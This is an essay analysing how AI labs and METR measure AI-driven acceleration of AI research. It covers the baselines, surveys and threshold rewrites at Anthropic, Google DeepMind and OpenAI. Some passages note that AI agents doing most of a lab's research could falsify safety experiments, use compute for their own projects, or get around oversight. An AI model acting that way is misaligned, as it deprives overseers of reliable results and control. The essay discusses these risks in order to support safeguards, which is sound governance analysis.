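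On replacement, the assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". In an example of uplift rather than replacement, one researcher explained that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

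### How much faster researchers must work to double the pace

Anthropic's staff reported being 12 times as fast in the same month that METR put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. These figures do not contradict each other, because research needs computing as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to

L^0.5 × K^0.5

where L is effective labour, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by how much faster AI makes them, and K is the computing available for experiments. Tripling L while K stays the same multiplies the pace by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. To double the pace of research, AI has to quadruple effective labour.

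The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about zero to 2.58. Tripling labour would multiply the pace by about 1.9 at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 1.5 at 0.5. The gain disappears only when the elasticity is near zero. The uncertainty about elasticity therefore matters less for a tripling of labour than for an unlimited supply of artificial researchers.

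Doubling the pace of overall AI progress is harder still, because models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, and faster researchers do not directly speed up the growth in compute. Cotra (2026) works through the implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Anthropic's 2025 estimate of a normal year is 35-fold growth in effective compute, or about 5.1 doublings, with about 2.1 from training compute and 3.1 from better software. Twice that pace would be 10.3 doublings a year. If training compute still contributes 2.1 of them, better software has to contribute 8.2, about 2.7 times as many as before. Since the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, effective labour has to rise by a factor of 2.7², or about 7.

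The table gives the same calculation for other rates of progress. It assumes that the whole acceleration comes from AI making researchers faster.

| Overall pace of AI progress | Pace of software improvement needed | Effective labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |

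Cotra reaches a similar range, from 4 to 9 times for a doubling of the pace, and then raises it to about 10 because each improvement in algorithms tends to be harder to find than the last. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace. When the pace doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the human workforce grows no faster, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

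Cotra observes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the estimate is uncertain enough to fit almost any answer the staff might have given. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.6 instead of 2, as METR's 80 per cent would imply, the labour needed would fall from about 7 times to 4, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. METR's full range of plausible figures, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to between about 2 and 19 times the labour.

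The calculation is more useful for going from productivity to progress, because it shows how a survey could mislead a laboratory. If researchers reported being three times as productive, then with these numbers software would improve 1.73 times as fast as before, and overall progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast. A laboratory relying on the survey alone might conclude that progress had tripled.

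### Why Google and Anthropic reached different results

Google DeepMind and METR published their findings within weeks of each other, so timing explains little of the difference between "no significant" acceleration and a doubling. Wording may explain part of it. A company could reasonably call a pace 1.2 or 1.3 times the old one insignificant, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 at Anthropic. At that low end of METR's range, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have similar rates of acceleration.

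Google assessed the whole process of AI research, whereas METR's public figures concern scores on well-specified tasks. If AI has mainly helped researchers make the kinds of improvement that benchmarks detect, progress on benchmarks will speed up more than research as a whole. METR says the link between its figures and broader real-world abilities is uncertain.

METR's result also depends on Anthropic's own past pace. A laboratory that was slow in 2024 and early 2025 and then caught up will show more acceleration than one that improved steadily, even if both are now equally fast. The figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, which suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic.

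Google did its own assessment, while outside evaluators examined Anthropic. METR saw internal models and data at Anthropic, and no outsider is known to have had similar access at Google. Google's finding of no significant acceleration kept it below a capability level that would have called for stronger protections. This is a reason to want a second opinion, but it is not evidence that the finding is wrong.

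There is probably also a real difference in how much the two companies benefit from AI, since they have different models and ways of working. Anthropic's models might be better at research engineering, its staff might hand over more of their work, or Google's researchers might spend more of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. The size of the difference is much harder to judge. An outside team with the same access at Google could rule out most of the other explanations by applying the same index and reference period to Gemini.

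## How a baseline tied to one laboratory can shift or be gamed

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both compare AI with their own researchers and their own past pace of progress. Researchers join and leave, their jobs change, and people remember the old pace less clearly over time. The same model can therefore be close to a capability level one year and far from it the next.

Much of the shift in a baseline is unintentional. A company hires different people or buys more chips for ordinary reasons, and the comparison changes as a side effect. Gaming means choosing a baseline, price or wording because of the answer it gives. The two are hard for an outsider to distinguish, because that requires knowing whether the company would have made the same choice if it had moved the result in the other direction, and companies rarely record that.

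It isn't always obvious whether a company wants to report that it has reached a capability level. A laboratory has a reason to stay below the level if reaching it would delay a release, but one that is about to sell shares may be happy to tell investors that AI is speeding up its research.

### When the worker changes

Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. An entry-level engineer hired in 2026 therefore does a different job from one hired in 2024.

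Suppose AI can do nine tenths of what a company's new researchers did in 2025, so the company starts hiring only researchers with three years' experience. They become its entry-level staff, and a model that had almost reached Anthropic's old threshold is now far from it. A company could deliberately get the same result by rewriting the job description for its junior grade.

Tests of the job can shift in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes CoBench, an Anthropic test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that the company's staff once solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Its best internal model in July, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent.

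Anthropic left out of CoBench the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. If those were half of an original thousand, Model 2 would solve 314 of the remaining 500 and presumably almost all of the excluded 500, or about 81 per cent of the full thousand. Anthropic set the 85 per cent mark for the harder collection, so this doesn't make the mark unfair. But if Anthropic again removed the solved problems for each new model and kept the mark at 85 per cent, models might never reach it.

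### When the period of comparison changes

Suppose AI makes a laboratory's progress 40 per cent faster each year than the year before. After three years, the laboratory is progressing 2.7 times as fast as at the start. If it always compares itself with the previous year, however, it measures a speed-up of 1.4 times and never a doubling, because the baseline already includes earlier gains from AI. Google DeepMind's phrase "historical rates" allows this comparison because it doesn't specify any years.

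Anthropic's current wording avoids the problem by specifying a baseline period without significant help from AI, but somebody still has to decide when the help became significant. METR's reference period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code for the last eight months of it. If AI had already sped up progress by an average of 10 per cent over that period, METR's estimate of 1.9 would rise to about 2.1 when measured against a pace without AI.

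A baseline fixed to one year does not rise as AI makes researchers more productive, but it becomes harder to reconstruct as time passes. OpenAI's High level depends on what its researchers could do in 2024. A researcher who now finishes six experiments a month may believe she would have finished two in 2024. If the true number was three, AI has doubled her output instead of tripling it, and nobody can check unless someone kept a record at the time. Colleagues who joined later cannot make the comparison from memory. Repeating the old conditions is also difficult, as METR found when developers declined to work without AI.

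The choice of models also affects the pace. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so anyone who tracks only public releases will miss it. Its importance also depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress, but beat Anthropic's next-best model by 8 points on CoBench.

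A laboratory could make its progress look slower to the public by not releasing its strongest models, and it might have good reasons not to release them, such as safety. METR dealt with this by dating each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it. Brinsa calls that day one of the most useful dates in the assessment.

### Prices, tools and the last human

If a laboratory is near the limit of a cost clause, the way it prices computing can put it on either side. Suppose Anthropic's research staff costs 1 billion dollars a year, and the chips to replace them would cost 3 billion to own and run but would bring in 7 billion if Anthropic rented them out. The AI is within Anthropic's factor of 5 if the chips are priced at the cost of owning and running them, but not if they are priced at the rent they would bring in. An accountant could defend either method, but switching methods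 in the year when that changed the answer would be harder to defend.

A model may also fail to replace a team because nobody has built the software it would need. Suppose it completes 30 per cent of a team's projects with ordinary tools, but would complete 80 per cent if six engineers spent three months connecting it to the company's experiment records and computing clusters. Google's definition concerns what a model "can" do, so the relevant figure is 80 per cent, but an assessor who tests the model before the engineers do this work will measure only 30 per cent. A laboratory seems more likely to leave the work undone through haste than on purpose, because AI that does research is worth a great deal to it. It may have to assess a model that its staff have used for only a few days.

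A company could also stay just short of full automation by requiring one person to approve every experiment. If she approves 200 plans in 20 minutes, she spends six seconds on each and is probably not adding much. The company could test this by running experiments without her approval for a month and asking other researchers to compare the results. If she rejects one plan in ten and is usually right, the work does depend on her. The company may also keep her as a sensible safeguard against sabotage, but that doesn't show that the AI can't do the job.

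A company can also rewrite the threshold, or define it so loosely that it can shift without a rewrite. The first version of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on tasks "listed in" an appendix. In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a participant pointed out that the appendix contained no definite list. According to the appendix, Anthropic would design the tests later, with outside advice. Critics accused the company of treating the threshold as a mere warning sign. Anthropic replied that its newer tests were stronger and that its October 2024 policy removed the ambiguity.

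### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

More recent disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI involve several of these problems at once. None of them proves bad faith.

By late 2025, Claude models were scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company began to rely on the judgement of its staff. The staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 most reported being about twice as productive at the median and more than three times as productive on average. These figures measure how much the model helped people work, whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

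For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company conducted the survey. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher.

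Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, that this was unlikely (below a 50 per cent chance). Anthropic then contacted the other five, who had chosen higher answers. It concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

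A bigger weakness was that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, all 16 would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

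Following up only the high answers can also bias the result, even if everyone is honest. Suppose three of the five people who gave high answers misread the question, and so did two of the eleven who gave low ones. Four people then believe that the model meets the threshold, two from each group. If the company checks only the five high answers, it corrects three mistakes, misses the other two and counts two believers instead of four.

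METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's framing might have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title included the threshold, and the heading of the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a whole field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The survey's conclusion therefore seems to have been right but poorly supported, and relying on such weak evidence would have been more dangerous with a stronger model.

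### Why Anthropic changed its threshold

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher from its policy in February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 report. The timing looks suspicious because almost a third of the people surveyed had at first given an answer that Anthropic needed to explain away, and the company expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous" with later models.

Anthropic attributed the wider rewrite to a different cause, a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause and moved some protections,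 including RAND's security level 4, into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Opus 4.6 did not exist when he started, which is fairly good evidence that the survey did not cause the change.

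His main complaint was about the higher levels. As he understood the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect its models against state-backed thieves once the models reached AI R&D-5, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of getting there within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought pausing unilaterally would be a mistake. As a result, he wrote, "our risk assessment was subject to distortive pressures".

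That admission matters because it comes from inside the company. When declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to do something it considers both impossible and unwise, the people assessing the model have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. Even honest assessors can reach that finding by asking for a little more evidence when the answer is unwelcome.

Karnofsky also argued that evidence often can't show whether a risk is high or low. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models posed a low risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a rigid policy, a company might spend years bearing the full burden of precautions against a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else.

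One reader who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* did not object to commitments that lapse when competitors ignore them, but complained that Anthropic's employees had not described the policy that way in conversation. Karnofsky partly concedes this, since he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Mowshowitz objects to the practice more generally. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a threshold, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross it. He would also like them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions look good so far.

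In April, Anthropic said that the threshold concerned the pace of progress, not productivity. A month earlier, its researchers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey, which would have put Anthropic well past a threshold based on productivity. But the original wording fits Anthropic's reading better, so the statement was a clarification.

The July change was more substantial. On 8 July, Anthropic added a second comparison to its policy, with the fastest pace the company had seen without much help from AI. In a risk report with a cut-off date one week later, Anthropic estimated its speed-up at just under 2. Adding a condition can only make a threshold harder to reach, but this one is reasonable because it prevents a company from counting recovery after a slow year as acceleration.

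### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

That report, published in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which also saw the private version, agreed that the risks were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was slightly below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Yet it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

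A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement was correct. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 per cent. If the indicator was about as uncertain as METR's estimate of 1.9, whose 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, there was roughly a 46 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

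Press coverage shows the effect. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic saw "signs of acceleration". In November, after METR published its findings, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The pace of development may have changed very little between the two reports.

Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning of a far larger danger, a gain in effective compute of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. A figure of 1.97 is therefore no reason to panic, but it is still worth reporting, because the warning is useful only if people get it early.

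The answer also depends on the baseline. The table compares METR's rough doubling, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, against four baselines. The figures for last year's pace and the boost from early AI tools are invented for illustration.

| Today's pace compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| the reference period | 2.0 times |
| the reference period, after removing a 10 per cent boost from early AI tools | 2.2 times |
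| the pace expected today without AI | 1.7 times |
| last year, if progress was by then 1.5 times as fast as in the reference period | 1.3 times |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, so that figure would fall short. Cotra used the same METR findings but a different baseline, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and treats AI's share of the speed-up as a separate condition.

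In early November, as Cotra reports, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had announced that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If expectations count, an indicator that stood at 1.97 in July and was rising might have justified the same announcement in August.

### Can anyone measure OpenAI's Critical level?

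In May 2026 a critic of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* argued that the company could not tell whether it had reached its Critical level for self-improvement. That level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The critic said OpenAI had not defined a "generational improvement", explained how to decide whether two improvements are equivalent, specified how many months count as several, or named a test for the superhuman agent.

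The critic supported this with an estimate by Epoch AI of how fast training methods improve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time of efficiency ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If OpenAI found that its efficiency now doubled every two months, that would be 2.3 times the old pace assuming an old doubling time of 4.5 months, and 7.2 times assuming 14.3. OpenAI's fivefold threshold lies between these two figures, so the company could honestly report either that it had reached the level or that it was less than halfway there.

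This objection is strong but not conclusive. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example, and anyone can count the weeks between two models. Deciding whether a later step is as large is harder, so a company could shift the result by calling a modest update a new generation or by understating a large improvement.

The critic also thought the level would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, a laboratory working at five times the old pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time, plus what it gained while speeding up. The critic put the total at roughly three years.

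The proposed alternative was to halt development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. This threshold would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but measuring it would take a lot of work. If METR used 50 tasks that each took a person two months, timing one person on each would take more than eight years of work in total. METR already finds the shorter tests difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

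### Making the baseline harder to move

The simplest way to protect the baseline from changes in the job is to keep a record of the job as it was. A laboratory could record everything a particular team did over three months: the requests it received, the tools and computing it had, what it delivered, and what its managers sent back. Later models would attempt the same work under the same conditions, so new hiring or a new job title wouldn't change the baseline.

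But a baseline fixed to the job as it was in one year goes out of date. By 2028, a model might be able to do everything a team did in 2026 and still be unable to do the work the team does by then. The laboratory must also keep the records of the old work out of its training data, or a model may reproduce memorized answers. Reporting results for both the old job and the current one would help, because the gap between them shows how much the job has changed.

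Accounting rules would settle most of the choices about cost. Before assessing a model, a company could publish the price it will use for computing, how it will count checking and errors, and how large a cost difference still counts as comparable. It could still pick convenient rules in the first year, but it couldn't easily change them later without people noticing.

When a statistics office changes how it calculates a price index, it can publish both versions for a while so that users can see the difference. A laboratory that changes a threshold could likewise apply the old and new versions together for a year. In August 2026, Anthropic could have published comparisons of its pace with its 2018–2024 pace, the pace it would expect without AI, and its fastest earlier pace, so that readers could see whether rewriting the threshold mattered.

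None of this helps much if only the company can see the data. Without METR's review of the survey, the public would not have learned how coarse the lowest answer was. METR asked Anthropic for larger samples, neutral wording and more information about how long each person had used the model. It also asked for measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research.

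Anthropic could veto both METR's review of the February report and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. METR saw far more for the acceleration assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so the public could check less of what METR had relied on.

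According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Still, publishing the full evidence could help competitors speed up, which is a real concern if faster progress is the danger. One way to avoid that risk is to show the evidence privately to a second evaluator or a government. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress should subpoena it.

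Reviews also take time. METR's review of the August report came out 16 weeks after the date the report covered. A laboratory moving at twice its old pace would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 32 weeks. The permanent evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could shorten that delay, especially as it intends to give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic would still choose them, so it could pick lenient ones. In May, OpenAI was behind Anthropic on outside review of self-improvement. According to the same critic, the system card for its GPT-5.5 model named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

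Measuring several laboratories reduces the influence of any one company's history, such as the slow earlier period that may have raised METR's estimate for Anthropic. But a comparison with competitors can also hide acceleration. If AI doubles the pace at every laboratory, each will look ordinary next to the others, so the comparison needs a fixed past period as well as several companies.

Public models alone won't be enough, because laboratories keep some of their strongest models internal. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could each contribute a few frozen jobs to a shared collection held by an outside evaluator. The evaluator would run each company's internal models on every job in the collection. Each company would then face work done by its competitors' teams, and could not make the test easier or harder by reorganising its own staff.

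## What the economic definition gains and loses as a trigger for protections

Google DeepMind has explained why it fears AI that can replace its researchers. It has not explained why replacement at comparable cost is the right sign that such AI has arrived. The best argument for that choice goes roughly like this:

1. The feared harm comes from AI doing AI research at scale.
2. If AI does a piece of work for no more than people cost, a laboratory can get far more of that work done just by buying computing.
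3. It is harder to train a model towards a whole job than towards a test.
4. So the danger begins when AI can replace researchers at comparable cost.

The three premises are roughly true, but they support the conclusion much better for what a laboratory might do with its own model than for what a thief might do with a stolen one.

### Where automation might lead

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the two dangers the participants discussed. As AI does more of the research, people oversee and understand less of it. Faster progress also leaves researchers and governments less time to notice new abilities and respond to them.

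That supports the first premise, but both dangers grow with the amount of research AI does, so they begin before AI can replace every researcher.

The participants agreed that runaway acceleration was possible and called for preparation now, though they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation might proceed. They do not discuss replacement definitions, so the last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

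| View | What happens | Result of relying on replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and faster progress soon removes each obstacle | a correct alarm, perhaps a late one |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too weak to drive further gains | possibly a false alarm |
| Amdahl's law | AI never manages some tasks, and these hold back the rest | no alarm, and less need for one |
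| Expanding pie | progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work, but may still be very fast | a missed danger |

The last row is the hardest for the definition to handle, because research speeds up without anyone becoming replaceable. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Later events have supported that objection. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, although METR (2026) thought the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

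The usual reply is to pair the replacement definition with an acceleration level, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic both do. This is a good reply, but it leaves a gap. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its acceleration threshold would not cover cases where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall pace flat. If the limiting factor were a chip shortage, a government that stole the model and had plenty of chips would not face the same limit.

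New evidence may not settle which of the four views is right. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away contrary data. For example, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which could be the start of an explosion, a one-off gain from automating the easy half of the work, or an expanding pie. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That counts slightly against the Amdahl's law view, but a bottleneck may not be visible until progress reaches it. A laboratory that can't tell which view is right needs triggers that work under several of them, which is another reason to use the pair.

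### What the cost clause adds

A laboratory can't hire another thousand excellent researchers by next month, because there are too few of them. If AI can do the same work, the laboratory can run as many copies as it can afford, so the price determines how much research it gets.

A hypothetical laboratory spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $9 billion on computing for experiments, and has another $1 billion to spend. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour times computing, the laboratory's options compare as follows.

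| What the extra $1 billion buys | Increase in labour or computing | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at the same cost as people | 100% more labour | 41% |
| AI researchers at 5 times the cost | 20% more labour | 10% |
| More computing for experiments | 11% more computing | 5% |
| AI researchers at 20 times the cost | 5% more labour | 2% |

If AI researchers cost 20 times as much as people, the laboratory would gain more by spending the same money on chips for experiments. This supports the view that uneconomic ability does little at scale. But the laboratory should prefer AI researchers to chips as long as they cost less than nine times as much as people, nine being the ratio of its spending on computing to its spending on staff. With these invented budgets, the danger begins well before costs are "approximately comparable", and Anthropic's factor of 5 is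 closer to the point where it begins.

A government that stole the model would weigh its costs differently. If it were willing to spend $20 billion a year, it could match the whole $1 billion research staff with AI that costs 20 times as much as people. A government that has no such researchers and can't recruit them would also compare the stolen model with going without, not with Google's payroll.

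Google DeepMind says in its framework that, as a frontier AI company, it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It uses this assumption to justify relying on evidence about its own progress. The assumption is reasonable for rival companies, but it addresses the worry about governments less well, because they may pay a price that no company would.

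Theft is also permanent, so if a thief copies a model that costs 20 times as much as a team, newer chips and better software will make the copy cheaper to run. The thief would not get the full fall in prices that customers see, because part of it comes from new, smaller models, but could use the stolen model to help build those too. Security that begins only when the model becomes cheap would therefore begin too late. The relevant date for theft is when the ability first exists at a price that some thief might eventually pay.

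*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold that fits this danger better. AI crosses it if it can quickly, for example within a year, improve itself or other AI enough that the improved AI could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It must do so with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. This threshold does not depend on workers' salaries. However, Clymer and colleagues could not propose a specific metric for it, and it would be dangerous for a laboratory to test for such a process by starting one.

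### Training towards the job

AI companies can train a model for a particular job, just as they can for a benchmark. An employee of a frontier AI company told the 2025 workshop that he had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Toner and colleagues point out that these companies also have unusually good data on how people do AI research, because their own staff do it.

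But training a model towards a test may raise its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that can do a research team's job has the ability that Google DeepMind fears, even if it was trained specifically for that job. So the third premise is right about what makes a good definition, even though companies are trying hard to train models to do the job.

The advantage shrinks when assessors have to apply the definition. They cannot directly observe whether AI "can replace the team", so they rely on surveys, internal data and, once again, benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks but cannot reproduce most of the other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.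 Toner and colleagues found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and that companies may have investors in mind when they choose what to share.

Outside evaluators are a partial remedy because they become involved only after the company has decided whether its model crossed the threshold, which is the judgment they would most want to check. Anthropic's requirement for outside review applies only if the company finds that its models have crossed the threshold. If it wrongly finds that they have not, no review is required, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request one anyway. Google DeepMind similarly aims to inform governments when it finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

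A law could require disclosure, but some workshop participants with government experience thought that companies already shared useful information informally and might become more guarded if lawyers had to approve everything. One option Toner and colleagues describe is to give governments the sensitive details and the public a more general account. That would suit a definition based on replacing workers, because the evidence that an AI system meets it consists largely of trade secrets.

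### Whether full replacement comes too late

Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. Full automation requires all four, and there may be little evidence of progress on the higher tasks until shortly before AI reaches the top. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. If both are right, a laboratory that waits for convincing signs of full replacement will not have most of these practices ready in time.

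Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to solve this, but its glossary puts them only "marginally earlier" than the levels. If a laboratory released a frontier model every six months and the alert went off one model ahead, the laboratory would have six months to prepare. Two years' notice would require an alert four models ahead, and an alert that early would often be wrong. Google DeepMind may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible when the threshold was badly placed, but it means an alert may not start any preparation.

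AI could cause some harms without fully replacing workers. AI agents that do most of a laboratory's research could falsify safety experiments or use the laboratory's computers for their own projects, even with people still in charge. Clymer and colleagues have a separate threshold for this, the "half-staff test". Under this test, AI has automated most of a laboratory's research and engineering if giving up AI would reduce productivity more than laying off half the laboratory's software engineers and researchers. This definition is also economic, but it measures how much the laboratory depends on AI, not whether AI could do the work without the laboratory's people.

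Google DeepMind covers part of this danger with a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically reviews the risk, including from its own use of the model. So it matters less for sabotage that the replacement definition takes effect late than it does for security against theft, where the strongest recommendation, security level 4, is tied to replacement alone.

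Society might get some extra time after AI reaches this level. Several participants at the workshop thought that AI able to do all of AI research would still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as manufacturing or biology. Others thought the ability would obviously carry over to such fields. Because the experts were split, a laboratory can't safely plan on this delay.

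### Five test cases

The table shows how three economic definitions apply to five hypothetical cases. The reference team costs $10 million a year unless the table gives another figure, and "approximately comparable" means within a factor of two. In the first, fourth and fifth cases, the AI can do the work of every research team.

| Case | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Half-staff test |
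|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the team at 20 times the cost | no | no | no, because the laboratory would hardly use it |
| Is cheap but replaces only juniors | no | no | possibly |
| Doubles everyone's output and replaces nobody | no | no | borderline |
| Costs $6 million, at two firms whose teams cost $10 million and $2 million | only at the first firm | at both | depends on how much each firm uses it |
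| Costs $30 million, while the team's pay rises from $10 million to $15 million | only after the rise | before and after | depends on how much the laboratory uses it |

In the 20-times case, "no" is a reasonable answer for the laboratory's own research, because it barely uses AI researchers and can wait to change how it supervises them. But the answer is a poor guide to protecting the weights from theft, which the laboratory should already be doing.

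The system that replaces only juniors is more dangerous than two of its three answers suggest. If junior work makes up half of every project and AI does it almost instantly, projects can go nearly twice as fast, with senior researchers as the new limit. AI would also write much of the laboratory's code, which creates chances for sabotage. Anthropic's old threshold, based on an entry-level researcher, would have applied to this system. It called for a response in proportion to the danger, a written case that Anthropic had identified and dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for companies that lay off entry-level engineers and hire research scientists, but warn that staff may be sidelined well before hiring patterns change.

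AI that doubles everyone's output almost exactly matches the half-staff test, because taking it away would halve the laboratory's effective labour, just as laying off half its researchers would. Yet on the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, doubling the labour makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.25 times as fast. That is far below Anthropic's acceleration threshold, and it is unclear whether Google would call the increase substantial. Better supervision of AI agents seems justified at this point, but exceptional security probably isn't, unless the trend is steep.

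Suppose two firms hold the same model and each compares it with its own staff. The model is equally useful to a thief at either firm, but the firm that pays its staff less will conclude that it needs less security, because its workers are harder to match on cost. Thieves will then target that firm. A firm with weaker researchers will reach the level sooner, because its teams are easier to match.

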